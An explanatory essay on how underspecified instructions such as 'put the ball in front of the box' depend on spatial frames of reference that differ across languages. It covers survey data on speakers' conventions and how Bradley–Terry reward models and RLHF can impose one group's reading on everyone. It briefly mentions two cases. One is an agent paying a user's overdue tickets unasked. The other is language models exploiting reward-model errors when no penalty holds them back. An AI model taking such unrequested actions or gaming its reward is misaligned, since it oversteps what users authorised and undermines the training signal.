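# Underspecified instructions and whose frame of reference a reward model enforces

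## Underspecified instructions, spatial frames of reference and reward models

An underspecified instruction leaves open something the listener needs to know to carry it out, so several actions satisfy it. Suppose a person and a robot stand side by side, facing a plain box whose sides all look alike, and the person says, "Put the ball in front of the box." An English speaker will usually want the ball on the near side, between the robot and the box. A speaker of Hausa, a West African language, will usually want it on the far side, because Hausa speakers tend to call the more distant of two visible objects the one "in front", as Beller, Singmann and colleagues note in *Turn around to have a look?* (2015). The robot has to choose a side, and either choice will be wrong for some speakers.

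The problem is awkward for AI systems trained partly with a reward model, a second model that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers and then use to score new answers. The score cannot depend on who is asking unless the reward model receives that information. If the near side scores higher, a robot trained on the scores will use the near side for everybody, including Hausa speakers. One group's convention, the interpretation its members use by default, then becomes the correct answer. The same can presumably happen with politeness, or with the length of a "short summary". Spatial words make a better test case because they have a short, exact list of possible interpretations, and psychologists have counted which speakers use which.

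### What the words leave open

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines a request to an agent as underspecified when its words, together with the available context, do not determine one intended sequence of actions. If the person had said a minute earlier, "keep the ball where I can reach it without walking round the box", that context would have settled which side the ball instruction meant. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which studies the instructions developers write for language models, calls a prompt underspecified when it omits an essential requirement, leaving several behaviours that are each valid but conflict with one another. Each complete way of filling the gap is a reading. The ball instruction has a near-side reading and a far-side reading, and a robot cannot combine them.

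This differs from the ambiguity of a word like "bat", which can mean an animal or a wooden club. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts such words with the phrase "one of my sisters", said by a speaker who has three. The phrase has one clear meaning but doesn't specify which sister. Context often fills such gaps without anyone noticing. A customer who orders filet mignon doesn't say whether it should be cooked, but would expect it cooked in a restaurant and raw at a butcher's.

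*How Relative is the Relative Frame of Reference?* (Beller and Bender, 2017) describes "in front of" and "behind" as "inherently underspecified". The words don't determine where the front is until the speaker adopts a coordinate system, so even perfect knowledge of word meanings would not be enough for a model to work it out.

There is some evidence that language models treat the two cases differently internally. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories after replacing pairs of ordinary words with invented ones. Merging two unrelated words, such as "marmelade" and "structure", gave a word with two meanings ("structalade"). Merging two related words, such as "mango" and "papaya", gave a general term ("papango"). In the models' internal activations, context shifted the double-meaning words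 towards one meaning or the other, while the general terms stayed general. The study used tiny models and single words, so the result may not carry over to whole instructions. It still shows where the difficulty lies, because a model can write a whole recipe and leave "papango" general, but a robot holding a ball must aim for a particular side of the box.

Vagueness is a separate problem. A vague word has borderline cases. "Put the ball near the box" is vague because ten centimetres is near, ten metres is not, and a competent speaker would be unsure about some distances in between. "In front of" is vague as well as underspecified, since a ball can be somewhat off the exact line and still count. Psychologists call the range of positions that people accept a region of acceptability. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests models that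 take images and text as input, sets this region at 180 degrees centred on the exact direction.

Settling the coordinate system does not resolve vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about "tall", noting that "tall for an eighteenth century French man" fixes the comparison but still leaves some of those men borderline. The two problems also differ in whether a compromise works. If "near" means 10 centimetres to one person and 50 to another, 30 will not annoy either of them much. If one person means the near side of a box and the other means the far side, a compromise puts the object inside the box, which suits neither.

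Terminology varies across the literature. *LHAW* (2026), a work on long tasks for AI agents, reserves "underspecification" for requests that an agent cannot complete without further information, and uses "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several complete answers. The ball instruction would be semantically ambiguous under these definitions.

Models often meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions), left some out of each prompt, and checked whether models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, a model satisfied an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. However, when a newer version of a model replaced an older one, 5.9% of omitted requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, nearly twice the rate for stated requirements. Models were best at meeting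 omitted requirements about format, and Yang and colleagues think this is because post-training, the stage of training that uses reward models, has already built in those habits.

An agent that interprets an underspecified request is guessing, even if it guesses well. She and her colleagues count it as a kind of misalignment when the agent acts on one interpretation without asking. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays overdue tickets, though the user never mentioned wanting that.

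### Absolute, intrinsic and relative frames

The ball instruction doesn't specify a frame of reference, the coordinate system that gives words such as "left" and "in front of" their direction. The linguist Stephen Levinson and colleagues based the standard classification of these frames on a survey of more than twenty languages. It uses three roles. The figure is the object to be located (the ball), the ground is the object used to locate it (the box), and the viewer is the person whose viewpoint the speaker may use.

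A plain box is too simple to show all the frames, so replace it for a moment with a toy car, which has a front of its own. The viewer stands south of the car and looks north. The car points east, and the ball lies a short way east of it. Three descriptions are then true at once:

- In an absolute frame, which takes its directions from the surroundings, the ball is east of the car.
- In an intrinsic frame, which takes them from the ground object's own sides, the ball is in front of the car.
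- In a relative frame, which takes them from a viewer, the ball is to the right of the car.

Each description fails under a different change. If the viewer walks to the north side and looks back, "right" becomes "left", but the other two descriptions still hold. If someone turns the car to face west, only "in front of" fails, because the ball is now behind the car. If the entire arrangement turns through 180 degrees, including the viewer, only "east" becomes wrong.

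Shusterman and Li, in *A framework for work on frames of reference*, distinguish intrinsic from relative frames by counting participants. An intrinsic description relates two things, the figure and a ground that supplies its own axes. A relative description needs a third, the viewer. "The ball is to the left of me" therefore counts as intrinsic, even though it mentions the speaker, because the speaker is both the ground and the owner of the axes. Levinson's classification also treats Manhattan's "uptown" and "downtown" as intrinsic, although they resemble compass directions, because they stop applying at the edge of the island and an absolute frame must extend without limit.

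The choice of frame can matter a good deal. Gaby (2012), in *The Thaayorre think of Time Like They Talk of Space*, imagines being told that the glass on the left holds wine and the glass on the right holds poison. The listener would need to know where the speaker was standing. Gaby studies Kuuk Thaayorre, an Australian language with dozens of absolute terms, a handful of intrinsic ones and no relative ones. Its words for the right-hand and left-hand sides always refer to the body's own sides. Because the Statue of Liberty faces roughly south-east, a Kuuk Thaayorre sentence placing Jan to its right is true only if Jan stands to the south-west of it, wherever the speaker is.

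Relative frames also leave open whose viewpoint to use. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a basketball on the far side of a car, with a woman standing in the scene. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car from the woman's, and to the right by the car's own sides. English speakers generally prefer the camera's viewpoint when none is specified. When an auditor finds a disagreement over "left", it may therefore have nothing to do with language groups. Two people who share every convention will still disagree if one uses the robot's viewpoint and the other uses their own.

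The opening example is designed to avoid most of these complications. The box has no front of its own, which rules out an intrinsic reading, and "in front of" is not a compass term, which rules out an absolute one. The person and the robot look in the same direction, so their viewpoints agree. Only a relative frame remains, but the instruction still has more than one reading.

### Reflection, translation and rotation

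The viewer's body defines the viewer's front, back, left and right. To say where a ball is relative to a box, a speaker has to map those axes onto the box, and Levinson distinguishes three ways of doing so.

The box is at the origin of a map, with x increasing to the east and y increasing to the north. The viewer stands south of the box, at (0, −3), and looks north, so the viewer's own front points along +y and their own right along +x. The ball is at (x, y).

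Translation slides the axes forward onto the box without turning them. The box's front points north, away from the viewer, as if the two were standing in a queue. The ball is in front of the box when y is positive and to its right when x is positive.

Reflection reverses the front–back axis and leaves left and right alone, as a mirror does. The box's front now points south, towards the viewer. The ball is in front when y is negative and to the right when x is positive.

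Rotation turns the axes through 180 degrees, as if the box were a person who had turned to face the viewer. Both axes reverse, so the ball is in front when y is negative and to the right when x is negative.

| Position of the ball | (x, y) | Reflection | Translation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South (near side) | (0, −1) | in front | behind | in front |
| North (far side) | (0, 1) | behind | in front | behind |
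| East | (1, 0) | to the right | to the right | to the left |
| South-east | (1, −1) | in front and to the right | behind and to the right | in front and to the left |

The rows differ in which variants they distinguish. With a ball due south, reflection and rotation give the same description, and only translation differs. With a ball due east, only rotation differs. Only the diagonal position produces three different descriptions. Beller and colleagues point out this limit for studies of human speakers, and it applies equally to tests of a model. Testing only "in front" and "behind" can't show whether a system swaps left and right.

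The table can also be read in reverse to find where a command would put the ball. "Put the ball in front of the box" has three relative readings but only two destinations, because reflection and rotation both put the ball on the near side. Adding "and to the right" gives each reading a different destination: the south-east corner under reflection, the north-east under translation and the south-west under rotation.

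In Lee and colleagues' examples, English uses reflection, Hausa uses translation and Tamil uses rotation. These are tendencies, and surveys find more than one variant among speakers of the same language. According to Beller and colleagues, many researchers treated reflection as the natural form of the relative frame, and some built that assumption into their experiments. The *New Reynell Developmental Language Scales*, a test of children's language development, also had it built in. A child who habitually used translation would presumably lose marks on such a test for answers that are correct by the standards of Hausa.

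### How choices between answers become a score

The people who wrote that test also wrote its answer key, which anyone who objects can look up. A reward model learns from data which answers to reward, so its criteria are harder to inspect.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data (records of which of two answers to a prompt a person chose) and train a reward model on it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

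Suppose the prompt is a picture of the box with the instruction "put the ball in front of the box". Answer A shows the ball on the near side of the box, and answer B shows it on the far side. An annotator, a person paid to compare such answers, prefers A. The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the annotator's reason. Few annotators could explain that they were using reflection even if asked.

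To turn such records into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An annotator is equally likely to choose either of two answers with the same score. The chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer is 73% when the score gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3.

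The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, a score, for a prompt and answer. These scores mean little at the start of training. For each record, the training program computes the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's actual choice, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the error. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the error is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. The program then changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's. The change is very small when the annotator's choice already had a high probability, and grows as that probability falls.

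Lambert points out that the formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 4.2 for the near-side answer is therefore uninformative on its own. Anyone auditing a reward model needs to look at the gap between the scores for the near-side and far-side answers to the same prompt.

The Bradley–Terry formula also rests on an account of why people disagree. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it from a model in which each answer has one underlying value, the annotator perceives that value plus some random error, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the model gives exactly the formula above. On this account, an annotator who picks B where most others pick A does so because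 of random error.

That is a reasonable description of two people hesitating between similar summaries, but it fits the ball badly. A Hausa speaker who picks the far side in picture after picture is following a convention, not making careless mistakes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects annotators' choices but does not reach the reward model. An annotator's convention, which is missing from the records here, qualifies. When annotators differ in this way, the fitted score works like the result of an unplanned vote.

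### From the score to another model's behaviour

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also add a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the starting model. Without this penalty, the language model tends to exploit the reward model's errors.

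Zeng and colleagues give the solution to this trade-off when the possible answers are known in advance. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β). In the ball example, suppose the starting model uses the near side half the time and the reward model scores the near side higher by 1. With β at 1, the trained model uses the near side 73% of the time, the same share as the formula predicts for the annotators' choices. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of the near side are e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost always uses the near side even though roughly a quarter of the annotators' choices went against it. Real training only approximates this solution, but a weak penalty still pushes a moderate gap in scores towards near-uniform behaviour.

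Developers can also skip the adjustment, generate several answers, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. If the candidates include both placements, the answer that puts the ball on the near side is then chosen however small its lead.

Some systems don't use a separate model that outputs a single number. Direct preference optimization, which Lambert also covers, trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. *CDRRM* (2026) reports a shift towards generative reward models, which write a critique or a chain of reasoning before they judge, sometimes against a rubric of written criteria. An advantage of these models for underspecified prompts is that they can be allowed to declare a tie, as in a widely used set of judge instructions that Lambert reprints. A rubric could also name the frame of reference. If it does not, the judging model has to find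 a frame elsewhere, as the robot did.

In the standard case, the reward depends only on the prompt and the answer. The ball instruction names no frame of reference, the picture of a plain box does not supply one, and the answer is only a ball in a certain place. Even so, the reward model will almost never give the near side and the far side exactly the same score. The obvious possible source of this preference is the habits of the annotators whose choices make up the preference data. It could also come from the written guidelines they worked under, or from the underlying language model's pretraining text.

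## Measuring which frame of reference a group of speakers uses

Before tracing a reward model's preference for the near side to its annotators, an auditor needs to know which side the annotators mean by "in front". Psychologists measure this by showing people drawings of a viewer, a ground object and a figure, and asking where the figure is. They infer the frame of reference from the description each person picks, which works only for some scenes.

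### Choosing the scenes

Translation, rotation and reflection all give different descriptions only when the ball is diagonal from the box. A poor choice of scenes distorts the count of reflection most, because reflection gives the same answer as rotation in every in-line scene, where the ball is directly in front of or behind the box, and the same answer as translation in every 90-degree scene, where the ball is directly to one side. A questionnaire with only "in front" and "behind" scenes would count translation accurately but could not distinguish reflection from rotation.

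If the ground object has its own front, speakers can also use that front as their frame of reference. In an example from Beller and colleagues, someone describes a circle as "in front of the arrow". The speaker could be using reflection, rotation, the arrow's own front, or some frame that researchers have not thought of yet.

The simplest way to handle ambiguous scenes is to discard them. This wastes answers, and Beller and colleagues object that it can also hide unexpected results. Researchers can only call a scene unambiguous relative to the frames they already know, so an unfamiliar habit might show up in the scenes they discarded.

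### Combining ambiguous and unambiguous answers

Beller and colleagues kept all their scenes and used a multinomial processing tree, a statistical model that treats each answer as the end of a chain of hidden yes-or-no steps. For a plain box, the chain has three steps. With probability f, the person uses one of the known frames instead of guessing or doing something else. Given that, they use translation with probability t. If they don't use translation, they use reflection with probability r and otherwise rotation. Among people using a known frame, the shares are therefore:

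translation = t
reflection = (1 − t) × r
rotation = (1 − t) × (1 − r)

To get the probability of an answer, the model adds up all the paths that lead to it:

- With the ball in line on the near side, "in front" has probability f × (1 − t), and "behind" has probability f × t.
- With the ball directly to the right, "to the right" has probability f × (t + (1 − t) × r), and "to the left" has probability f × (1 − t) × (1 − r).
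- With the ball near and to the right, "in front and to the right" has probability f × (1 − t) × r, which is the share of reflection alone.

In-line scenes alone cannot distinguish reflection from rotation, but in-line and 90-degree scenes together can. If, ignoring f, 36% of people call a near-side ball "in front" and 12% call a ball on the right "to the left", those 12% must be using rotation. The 36% include everyone who uses reflection or rotation, so reflection accounts for 24% and translation for the remaining 64%. Researchers can then check the result directly with diagonal scenes. In practice, a program searches for the values of f, t and r that make the whole set of observed answers most probable.

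The subtraction assumes that a group has the same habits in every scene. If people used reflection for in-line scenes and translation for diagonal ones, no single pair of values for t and r would match their answers. Beller and colleagues tested this assumption, and the full model fitted the data from all four of their languages well (p = 0.71, where a low value would signal a misfit). They then cut the model from 176 parameters to 22, mostly by sharing values across scenes and languages. The smaller model failed the same test of fit. They accept this because they wanted the smaller model to capture the main patterns without fitting noise, but the poor fit is a reason to read the final percentages alongside the raw counts.

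### What speakers of seven languages chose

The 2015 survey covered 137 Germans, 137 Americans, 70 students in Shanghai and 116 pupils at a Tongan high school. About half of each sample saw scenes in front of a viewer, and the rest saw scenes behind one. Each participant saw 12 sketches drawn from above. Six had a ground object without a front, such as a square or a flower, and six had one with a front, such as an arrow or a scorpion. The drawn viewer always faced the same way as the participant. For each sketch, the participant chose one of eight descriptions, from "in front of" to "behind and to the right of". Beller and Bender later gave the same scenes to speakers of Norwegian and Farsi on paper, and to speakers of German and Japanese online.

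The table shows the percentage of people who preferred each variant when the ground object was plain and in front of the viewer. A person counts as preferring a variant if it fits at least four of their six answers and fits more of them than any other variant does.

| Sample | People | Reflection | Translation | Rotation | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (2015) | 69 | 88.4 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
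| German (2017) | 140 | 88.6 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Norwegian (2017) | 32 | 71.9 | 21.9 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| US English (2015) | 66 | 71.2 | 22.7 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Farsi (2017) | 66 | 40.9 | 28.8 | 10.6 | 19.7 |
| Japanese (2017) | 109 | 36.7 | 48.6 | 1.8 | 12.8 |
| Mandarin (2015) | 36 | 16.7 | 38.9 | 8.3 | 36.1 |
| Tongan (2015) | 52 | 7.7 | 57.7 | 7.7 | 26.9 |

Reflection is the most common preference in five of the eight samples, but it is close to universal only among Germans. Norwegian is a Germanic language like German, yet the Norwegian sample looks more like the American one.

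Divisions within the groups matter as much as differences between them. A robot could identify the speaker's language and follow that language's most common reading of "put the ball in front of the box". Only the translation reading puts the ball on the far side. If people give commands the way they describe scenes, the robot would choose the wrong side for about 7% of Germans, 24% of Americans, 36% of Farsi speakers and 44% of Japanese speakers, counting only those with a clear preference. No rule based on language alone could do better on these samples.

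The processing tree puts translation at 64% among Mandarin and Tongan speakers, reflection at 24% and rotation at 12%. It assigns both languages the same values and leaves out answers that fit no known frame. Translation's share was lower in the raw answers to plain scenes that could identify it, at 41.7% among Mandarin speakers and 54.8% among Tongan speakers.

For these scenes, about 5% of the Germans' answers and 4% of the Americans' fitted no known frame, compared with 18% of the Mandarin speakers' and 25% of the Tongans'. Beller and colleagues found signs of two other strategies in the harder scenes. Some participants seem to have taken front and back from the ground object but left and right from the viewer. Others seem to have ignored the ground object and said where the figure was relative to the viewer or to themselves. A test that offers only pictures of the three textbook readings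 would misclassify these people.

When the ground object had a front, some people switched to the intrinsic frame. About 20% of Farsi speakers, 14% of Mandarin speakers and 9% of Tongans preferred it, compared with 3% of Americans. The share of Farsi speakers with no clear preference rose from 20% to 41%. Ground objects without a front are therefore better for measuring only the relative variants.

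The objects should also be in front of the viewer, because a scene behind the viewer cannot reveal whether a person uses translation or reflection. A person who uses translation can slide their axes straight backwards, so that the object faces the same way they do and its front is the side nearest them. A person who uses reflection can also go on calling the near side the front. When the scene was behind the viewer, the most common type of answer in every language was to call the near side the front and keep the viewer's own left and right. For plain objects, between 78% and 90% of each sample preferred this answer, except among Tongans, where just under half did and about as many had no clear preference. The figures were lower for objects with a front, at 41% of Farsi speakers and 27% of Tongans.

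### Consistent people in divided groups

A divided sample could consist of people with firm but different habits, or of people who waver from one scene to the next. The difference matters for a reward model because wavering is something like the random error that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, whereas a firm habit pushes a person's choices in the same direction every time.

Beller and colleagues scored each person's consistency as the share of their answers that fitted their best-matching variant. For plain objects in front of the viewer, the average was 92% for both Germans and Americans, 75% for Mandarin speakers and 67% for Tongans. In the later surveys it was 89% for Norwegians, 87% for Japanese speakers and 80% for Farsi speakers. Americans almost always kept to one variant, but for more than a fifth of them that variant was translation. An American who prefers the far side is therefore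 probably not making a mistake, and would probably give the same answer if asked again.

The lower scores are harder to interpret because the measure counts an ambiguous answer toward every variant it fits. Two of the six plain scenes had the ball at 90 degrees, where reflection and translation coincide. Someone who chose between reflection and translation by coin toss in every scene would therefore score 79% on average, and would count as having a "preference" about five times in eight. The German, American, Norwegian and Japanese averages are above 79%, the Farsi average is about equal to it, and the Mandarin and Tongan averages are below it. The averages alone therefore don't establish that most Farsi, Mandarin or Tongan speakers have a settled habit. An auditor could make the test stricter by using six diagonal scenes, where the same coin-tosser would average only 66%.

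Beller and colleagues found further evidence of stability when they checked whether people with a clear variant for plain objects kept it for objects with a front. Across the four languages, 77% kept their variant and 2% switched to a different one. The rest adopted the object's own front or no longer showed a clear preference. Tongans were again less settled, with 45% keeping their variant. The evidence suggests that disagreement among Americans is mostly between people, while some of the disagreement among Tongans comes from individuals being inconsistent.

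Most of the participants were students, and the Tongan pupils had an average age of 16, so the table's figures may not hold for older or less educated speakers. Some samples are also small. The Norwegian figure for translation is seven out of 32 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 39%.

The sketches are another limitation, since people rarely look at boxes from directly above. However, Beller and colleagues point out that their German, American and Tongan results match those from other methods, and that a further study with photographs reproduced the German ones. A more serious limitation for reward modelling is that participants chose words to describe a scene, whereas an annotator is given the words and chooses between scenes. People probably use the same convention for both tasks, but these surveys did not test the annotator's task.

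### Hausa, and objects that move

Long before these surveys, the linguist C. A. Hill compared Hausa with English in work published in 1978 and 1982. According to Beller and colleagues, Hill called the Hausa preference for translation the in-tandem prototype and the English preference for reflection the mirror-image prototype.

This work supports a general preference for translation among Hausa speakers, but Beller and colleagues give no percentage. The table gives good reason not to assume that every Hausa speaker uses translation, since more than a fifth of the American sample did not use reflection, even though English speakers generally prefer it.

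Hill also found that English-speaking adults often switch to translation when something is moving, so that the object farther along in the direction of travel is "in front". Someone in a moving car who says "the lorry in front of the bus" may well mean a lorry beyond the bus. A measurement made with still pictures may therefore not apply to instructions the same speakers give a moving robot. Age might also matter. In a 1972 study by Harris and Strommen, about 25% of English-speaking children preferred translation even for stationary objects without a front.

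### Languages that use "north" or "uphill" for "left"

The speakers in the table could all choose among versions of the relative frame, but some languages hardly use that frame at all. *Can language restructure cognition?* (Majid, Bowerman and colleagues, 2004) lists the frames that speakers of 20 languages use for small objects within reach. The relative frame is the only preferred frame in just three of them, Dutch, English and Japanese. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, use an absolute frame even for the body, and would tell someone that there is an ant on their "south leg".

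Tzeltal, a Mayan language, has a different absolute system. In Tenejapa, a municipality in the Mexican state of Chiapas, the land slopes down from south to north, and Tzeltal speakers call the more southerly of two objects the "uphill" one, even on flat ground. They use one term for both east and west, the directions across the slope.

Researchers find out which frame of reference a group prefers by getting people to talk to each other. In the Man and Tree test, two people sit side by side with a screen between them and identical sets of photographs. One describes a photograph so that the other can find it, and the experimenter records which frames they use. Li and Gleitman (2002), in *Turning the tables*, ran a version with four pairs of American students and pictures of a toy girl and an umbrella. Relative descriptions ("to the left of the umbrella") made up 82% of the total and intrinsic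 ones ("facing the umbrella") made up 18%. None were absolute. One advantage over a questionnaire is that the researcher does not have to supply a list of answers.

A memory task then checks whether people use the same frame when they are not describing anything. Brown and Levinson (1993), in *Linguistic and Non Linguistic Coding of Spatial Arrays*, used it to compare people from Tenejapa with Dutch speakers. In Li and Gleitman's version, it works like this:

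1. The participant sits at a table and studies three toy animals in a row. The animals all face north, which is the participant's right.
2. The experimenter takes the animals away and waits 30 seconds.
3. The participant turns through 180 degrees to face an empty table. North is now on the participant's left.
4. The experimenter hands back the animals in a random order and says, "Make it the same."
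5. If the participant makes the animals face north again, they have kept the absolute direction. If the participant makes them face right, which is now south, they have kept the direction relative to their own body.

Most of the people from Tenejapa kept the animals facing north, and most of the Dutch kept them facing right. Other versions gave similar results. In one, the participant had to remember a card with a large dot and a small dot, and then find the matching card on the other table. Majid and colleagues count anyone who gave the same type of answer in six of eight trials as consistent, and by that criterion they classify more than 80% of Tzeltal speakers as absolute thinkers.

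The instruction "Make it the same" is itself underspecified, because both arrangements satisfy it and the experimenter does not say which one is wanted. The two groups resolve this ambiguity differently, and much of the argument over the experiment is about how they do so.

### Does language cause the habit?

Stephen Levinson and his colleagues concluded that speaking a language trains people to remember the world in that language's preferred frame of reference. This is a version of the idea, associated with the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, that the language people speak influences how they think. Li and Gleitman doubted Levinson's conclusion because the groups differed in more than language. The Tenejapans did the task outdoors on their hill, near a large building, while the Dutch did it in a laboratory.

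Li and Gleitman tested only English-speaking students in Philadelphia and changed the surroundings, to separate the two factors. Ten students tested indoors with the window blinds down behaved much as the Dutch had. Another ten had the blinds up and could see the library across the street, and about half of them chose the absolute arrangement, as did about half of 20 students tested on a lawn. Most students used the same solution throughout. The difference between the two indoor groups was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.056), but the difference between the lawn group and the group with the blinds down was significant (p = 0.035).

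In a second experiment, Li and Gleitman put a small styrofoam ornament of two kissing ducks at one end of each table, and nobody mentioned it. For 20 students, the ducks were on their right at both tables, and these students mostly kept the animals' direction relative to their own bodies. For another 20, the ducks were at the south end of both tables, and these students mostly kept the compass direction. The placement of the ducks was enough to produce either the Dutch or the Tenejapan result (p = 0.003).

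Li and Gleitman concluded that people use whatever landmarks they have. On their account, a small community that shares a hill comes to rely on it in both speech and memory, while strangers in a large city use their own bodies as the reference point instead. They add that rats and infants also change strategy when landmarks change, though neither has a language that could cause the change.

Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002), in *Returning the tables*, replied that the duck experiment had confused two frames. Turning the participant around shows whether they remember directions relative to their own body. If they don't, turning them can't show whether they are using a compass direction or another object. A student could have remembered that the animals faced away from the ducks, which would produce both of the duck results without any sense of north. English speakers often describe things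 by reference to nearby objects. To tell the frames apart, an experimenter would also have to move the landmark. Levinson and colleagues ran further versions of the experiments and reported results consistent with an influence of language.

The objection is a good one, but part of Li and Gleitman's point still holds. The same people, speaking the same language, interpreted "make it the same" differently when the surroundings changed, so a group's convention measured in a bare laboratory may not hold in a cluttered kitchen.

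The dispute resumed in 2011, when Li, Abarbanell, Gleitman and Papafragou tested what Tzeltal speakers could do rather than what they preferred. Bohnemeyer and Levinson describe one of the experiments in *Framing Whorf*. Participants memorised a card with two coloured dots, carried it in a closed box to another table while turning round, and picked out the card that matched the one in the box. For some participants the box turned with their bodies, while others kept it pointing the same way in the room. Each task had one correct answer. People whose box turned with them did slightly better, although their language supposedly gave them little practice in thinking that way.

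Bohnemeyer and Levinson reply that this task does not need a relative frame, because a participant could remember which dot was near which hand, and Tzeltal has words for the hands. They prefer a test that requires people to tell a shape from its mirror image. In an earlier study by Levinson and Brown, Dutch speakers did this reliably, but only one of 16 Tenejapans could learn to, and 13 still accepted mirror images as the same shape after explicit training.

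Haun, Rapold, Janzen and Levinson also reported in 2011 that people found it hard to change frames. Dutch children and children who spoke Hai||om, a Namibian language that favours an absolute frame, had difficulty rebuilding an arrangement in the frame their own language did not favour. When the researchers increased the number of objects from three to eight, the Hai||om speakers' preference for absolute directions became almost total. This counts against the idea that everyone falls back on their own body as a reference when a task gets difficult.

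*Competing Perspectives On Frames Of Reference In Language And Thought* (2018), a later study, found more flexibility, concluding from five experiments that both English and Tzeltal speakers can use both systems. In the first experiment, however, which followed the method of Haun and colleagues, only the English speakers could use their less familiar system when the instructions were phrased in it.

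Both sides accept that the groups differ in which frame they use when free to choose. According to Bohnemeyer and Levinson, even the researchers who challenged the Tenejapan findings had replicated them. There is also good evidence that people can use frames they don't normally choose. Preference matters more than ability here, because someone writing "put the ball in front of the box" is unlikely to try out every frame first, and an annotator comparing two pictures may not either.

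The two sides also disagree about how participants interpret "make it the same". Li and Gleitman think participants use the way their community usually talks about space to guess what the experimenter wants. Bohnemeyer and Levinson find this implausible. They argue that if someone asked for a desk, computer and phone to be set up "the same way" against the opposite wall, people would act on the first interpretation that came to mind, and nobody would ask whether "the same" meant from left to right or from north to south.

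Li and Gleitman recorded that 20% of students asked what "the same" meant when the blinds were down, and 70% asked when landmarks were visible. People seem to notice that an instruction is underspecified when something in the scene suggests another reading, and otherwise to follow their convention without realising there was a choice. An annotator looking at a plain box in an empty picture sees little to suggest another reading.

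### Guessing a writer's convention from the language of a prompt

If language is the only cause of these habits, a developer who wants an AI system to respect different conventions can do fairly well by identifying the language of a prompt and looking up the reading that goes with it. This works less well if schooling, terrain or contact with another language also shapes the habits, because the language of the prompt is then an imperfect guide to what its writer means.

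Tamil shows most clearly that speakers of the same language can prefer different frames of reference. The linguist Eric Pederson studied two Tamil-speaking communities. When describing small objects, people in the city of Madurai preferred relative terms and people in a rural community preferred absolute ones, although Tamil has words for both. In the memory tests, the row of animals showed no reliable difference between the communities, but a substitute task did. The difference in speech alone matters for interpreting prompts, because knowing only that a prompt is in Tamil is not enough to predict which frame its writer will use.

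The cause of such differences is less clear. Among ten communities that Majid and colleagues compared, city dwellers tended to use a relative frame and rural people an absolute one. They doubt that city life explains this, partly because the rural speakers of Yucatec, a Mayan language of Mexico, prefer a relative frame. But Le Guen (2011), in *Speech and Gesture in Spatial Language and Cognition Among the Yucatec Mayas*, notes that researchers disagree about which frame the Yucatec Maya prefer, and argues that they need to study gestures as well as speech. Yucatec speakers can point accurately towards distant places even when their words contain no absolute direction, so a count based only on words could miss part of what they convey.

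Levinson and colleagues checked whether literacy or years of schooling predicted which frame people used in memory tasks. They found no general correlation, but speakers of Tamil and of Belhare, a language of Nepal, were exceptions. Both groups are in contact with people who use relative systems, so schooling may matter mainly where it exposes people to a different way of talking about space.

Contact with Spanish may have a similar effect in Mexico. Bohnemeyer and Levinson mention a study by Polian and Bohnemeyer that found a little relative language among bilingual speakers in the town of Tenejapa and almost none in other Tzeltal-speaking communities. *Time and Space in Tzeltal* reports that schooling has also expanded in Tenejapa, where most people now complete at least the sixth grade and those who learn to read do so in Spanish. The original table-turning results date from the early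 1990s, so they may not describe younger speakers today.

A larger project led by Jürgen Bohnemeyer set out to separate these influences by comparing speakers of indigenous languages across Mexico and Central America. The region suits this comparison because neighbouring communities differ in landscape, language and how much Spanish they use. A summary of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants, lists ecology, ways of making a living, bilingualism and education among the factors the project was designed to examine. *The cultural transmission of spatial cognition*, published by Bohnemeyer and his colleagues in 2014, reports results from the project. Its title reflects a view that Bohnemeyer and Levinson also defend, that people learn a frame from the speech and gestures around them. On that view, two communities with the same first language can pass on different habits.

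English prompts are probably the hardest case, because so many people write English as a second language. A Hausa speaker who types "in front of the box" may mean the far side, as in Hausa, or may have learned the usual English convention. In 2004, Majid and colleagues listed the effects of being bilingual in languages with different frames as an open question. The Tenejapan finding shows that some bilingual speakers use relative terms, but not which variant they use or whether their usage changes when they switch languages.

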